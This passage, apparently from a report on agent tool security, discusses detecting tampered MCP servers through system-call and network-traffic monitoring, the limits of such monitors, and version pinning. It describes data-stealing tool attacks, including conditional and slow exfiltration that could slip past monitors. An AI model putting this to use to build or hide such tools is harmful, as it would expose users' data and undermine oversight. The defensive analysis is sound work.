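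Detectors trained on such records did much better. On the tampered servers that Cisco's scanner had handled badly, the best detector, a small language model, caught 98.1% of harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless ones. One kind of attack stole information by writing it to a log. Detectors given only the agent's conversation and the tool descriptions scored an average of 0.59 on this attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only system calls, they scored 0.98.

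The 98.1% comes from a test on kinds of attack that were also in the training data. When King and colleagues left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, the same type of model still scored 0.92 on that family. The score fell to 0.76 when they also hid most network addresses and the names of temporary files. The model had evidently relied partly on those details, which may differ in a real attack.

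These detectors classify sessions rather than tools, which matters when a tool misbehaves only sometimes. King and colleagues normally count a session as malicious only if the harm occurred. When they counted every session in which a tampered tool or file was present, the trained detectors' scores fell by 0.08 to 0.18. A monitor has little to record from a tampered tool that the agent hasn't used. A month without alarms is therefore good evidence of what the tool did that month, but weaker evidence of what it will do next.

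Another approach is to monitor network traffic. In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted 29 kinds of attack into 139 real MCP servers without changing the tools' descriptions or answers. Three scanners that read tool descriptions found almost nothing, as expected, since the descriptions were unchanged. ShieldNet, a small language model trained on the traffic, caught nearly all the tampered tools and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless ones. General-purpose models shown the same traffic flagged 26.5% to 34.4% of harmless tools, often because they mistook routine network messages for an attack.

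Every attack in this test set ran each time the agent called the tool, so none was conditional. Yuan and colleagues leave conditional, delayed and slow attacks to future work. A conditional attack should be about as visible as any other when it runs, because the stolen data still has to leave the machine. A tool that sent out a few characters a day might be much harder to catch.

Live monitoring has several costs:

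- **Harm comes first.** In its default setting, ShieldNet raises the alarm an average of 5.8 seconds after the attack is complete. A setting that examines shorter stretches of traffic cuts this to 0.4 seconds, but false alarms rise from 2.9% to 16.5% of harmless calls.
- **Somebody has to deal with the alarms.** At 2.9%, an agent that made 1,000 harmless tool calls a day would cause about 29 false alarms.
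- **The monitor needs access to everything.** ShieldNet decrypts the agent's web traffic, including any customer details in it. Without decryption, it flagged 89.7% of harmless tools.
- **It takes time and equipment.** ShieldNet adds about 21% to the length of a normal session and needs a graphics processor.

Even a late alarm lets the company remove the tool after the first incident, and the risk of setting off an alarm can help deter a provider with much to lose.

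Yuan and colleagues exclude remote servers because what a server does after receiving a request need not pass through the customer's machine. Live monitoring of a remote tool can therefore only check results, for example by comparing each charge with its quote.

### Pinning a version and checking updates

A check of a local tool applies only to the version checked. Zhao and colleagues point out that the provider's configuration may make the agent's application fetch the newest version each time it starts. A user can then read the code, find nothing wrong, and be running different code after the next restart.

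*Version pinning* prevents this. The company's configuration specifies one exact version, and ideally a cryptographic fingerprint of its files, so that the application rejects anything else. A company that had pinned a clean version of postmark-mcp would not have received the one that copied emails. Zhao and colleagues describe the risk of automatic updates but do not measure how much pinning reduces it, so the argument for pinning is based on how it works.

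Pinning also blocks security fixes, so the company has to update at some point, and it should check each update as if it were a new tool. This is easier than the first check because the reviewer can concentrate on what changed. A single added line, like the one in postmark-mcp, is much easier to notice when comparing two versions than when reading a whole package. The company can also run the old and new versions on the same requests and investigate any difference that the provider hasn't announced.

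A pinned package can still misbehave if the pinned version already contains the switch, such as code that waits for a certain date. It can also download more code while running or depend on packages that the company hasn't pinned.

With a remote server, the company has nothing to pin except the tool descriptions, so it has to rely on repeated, unannounced checks.
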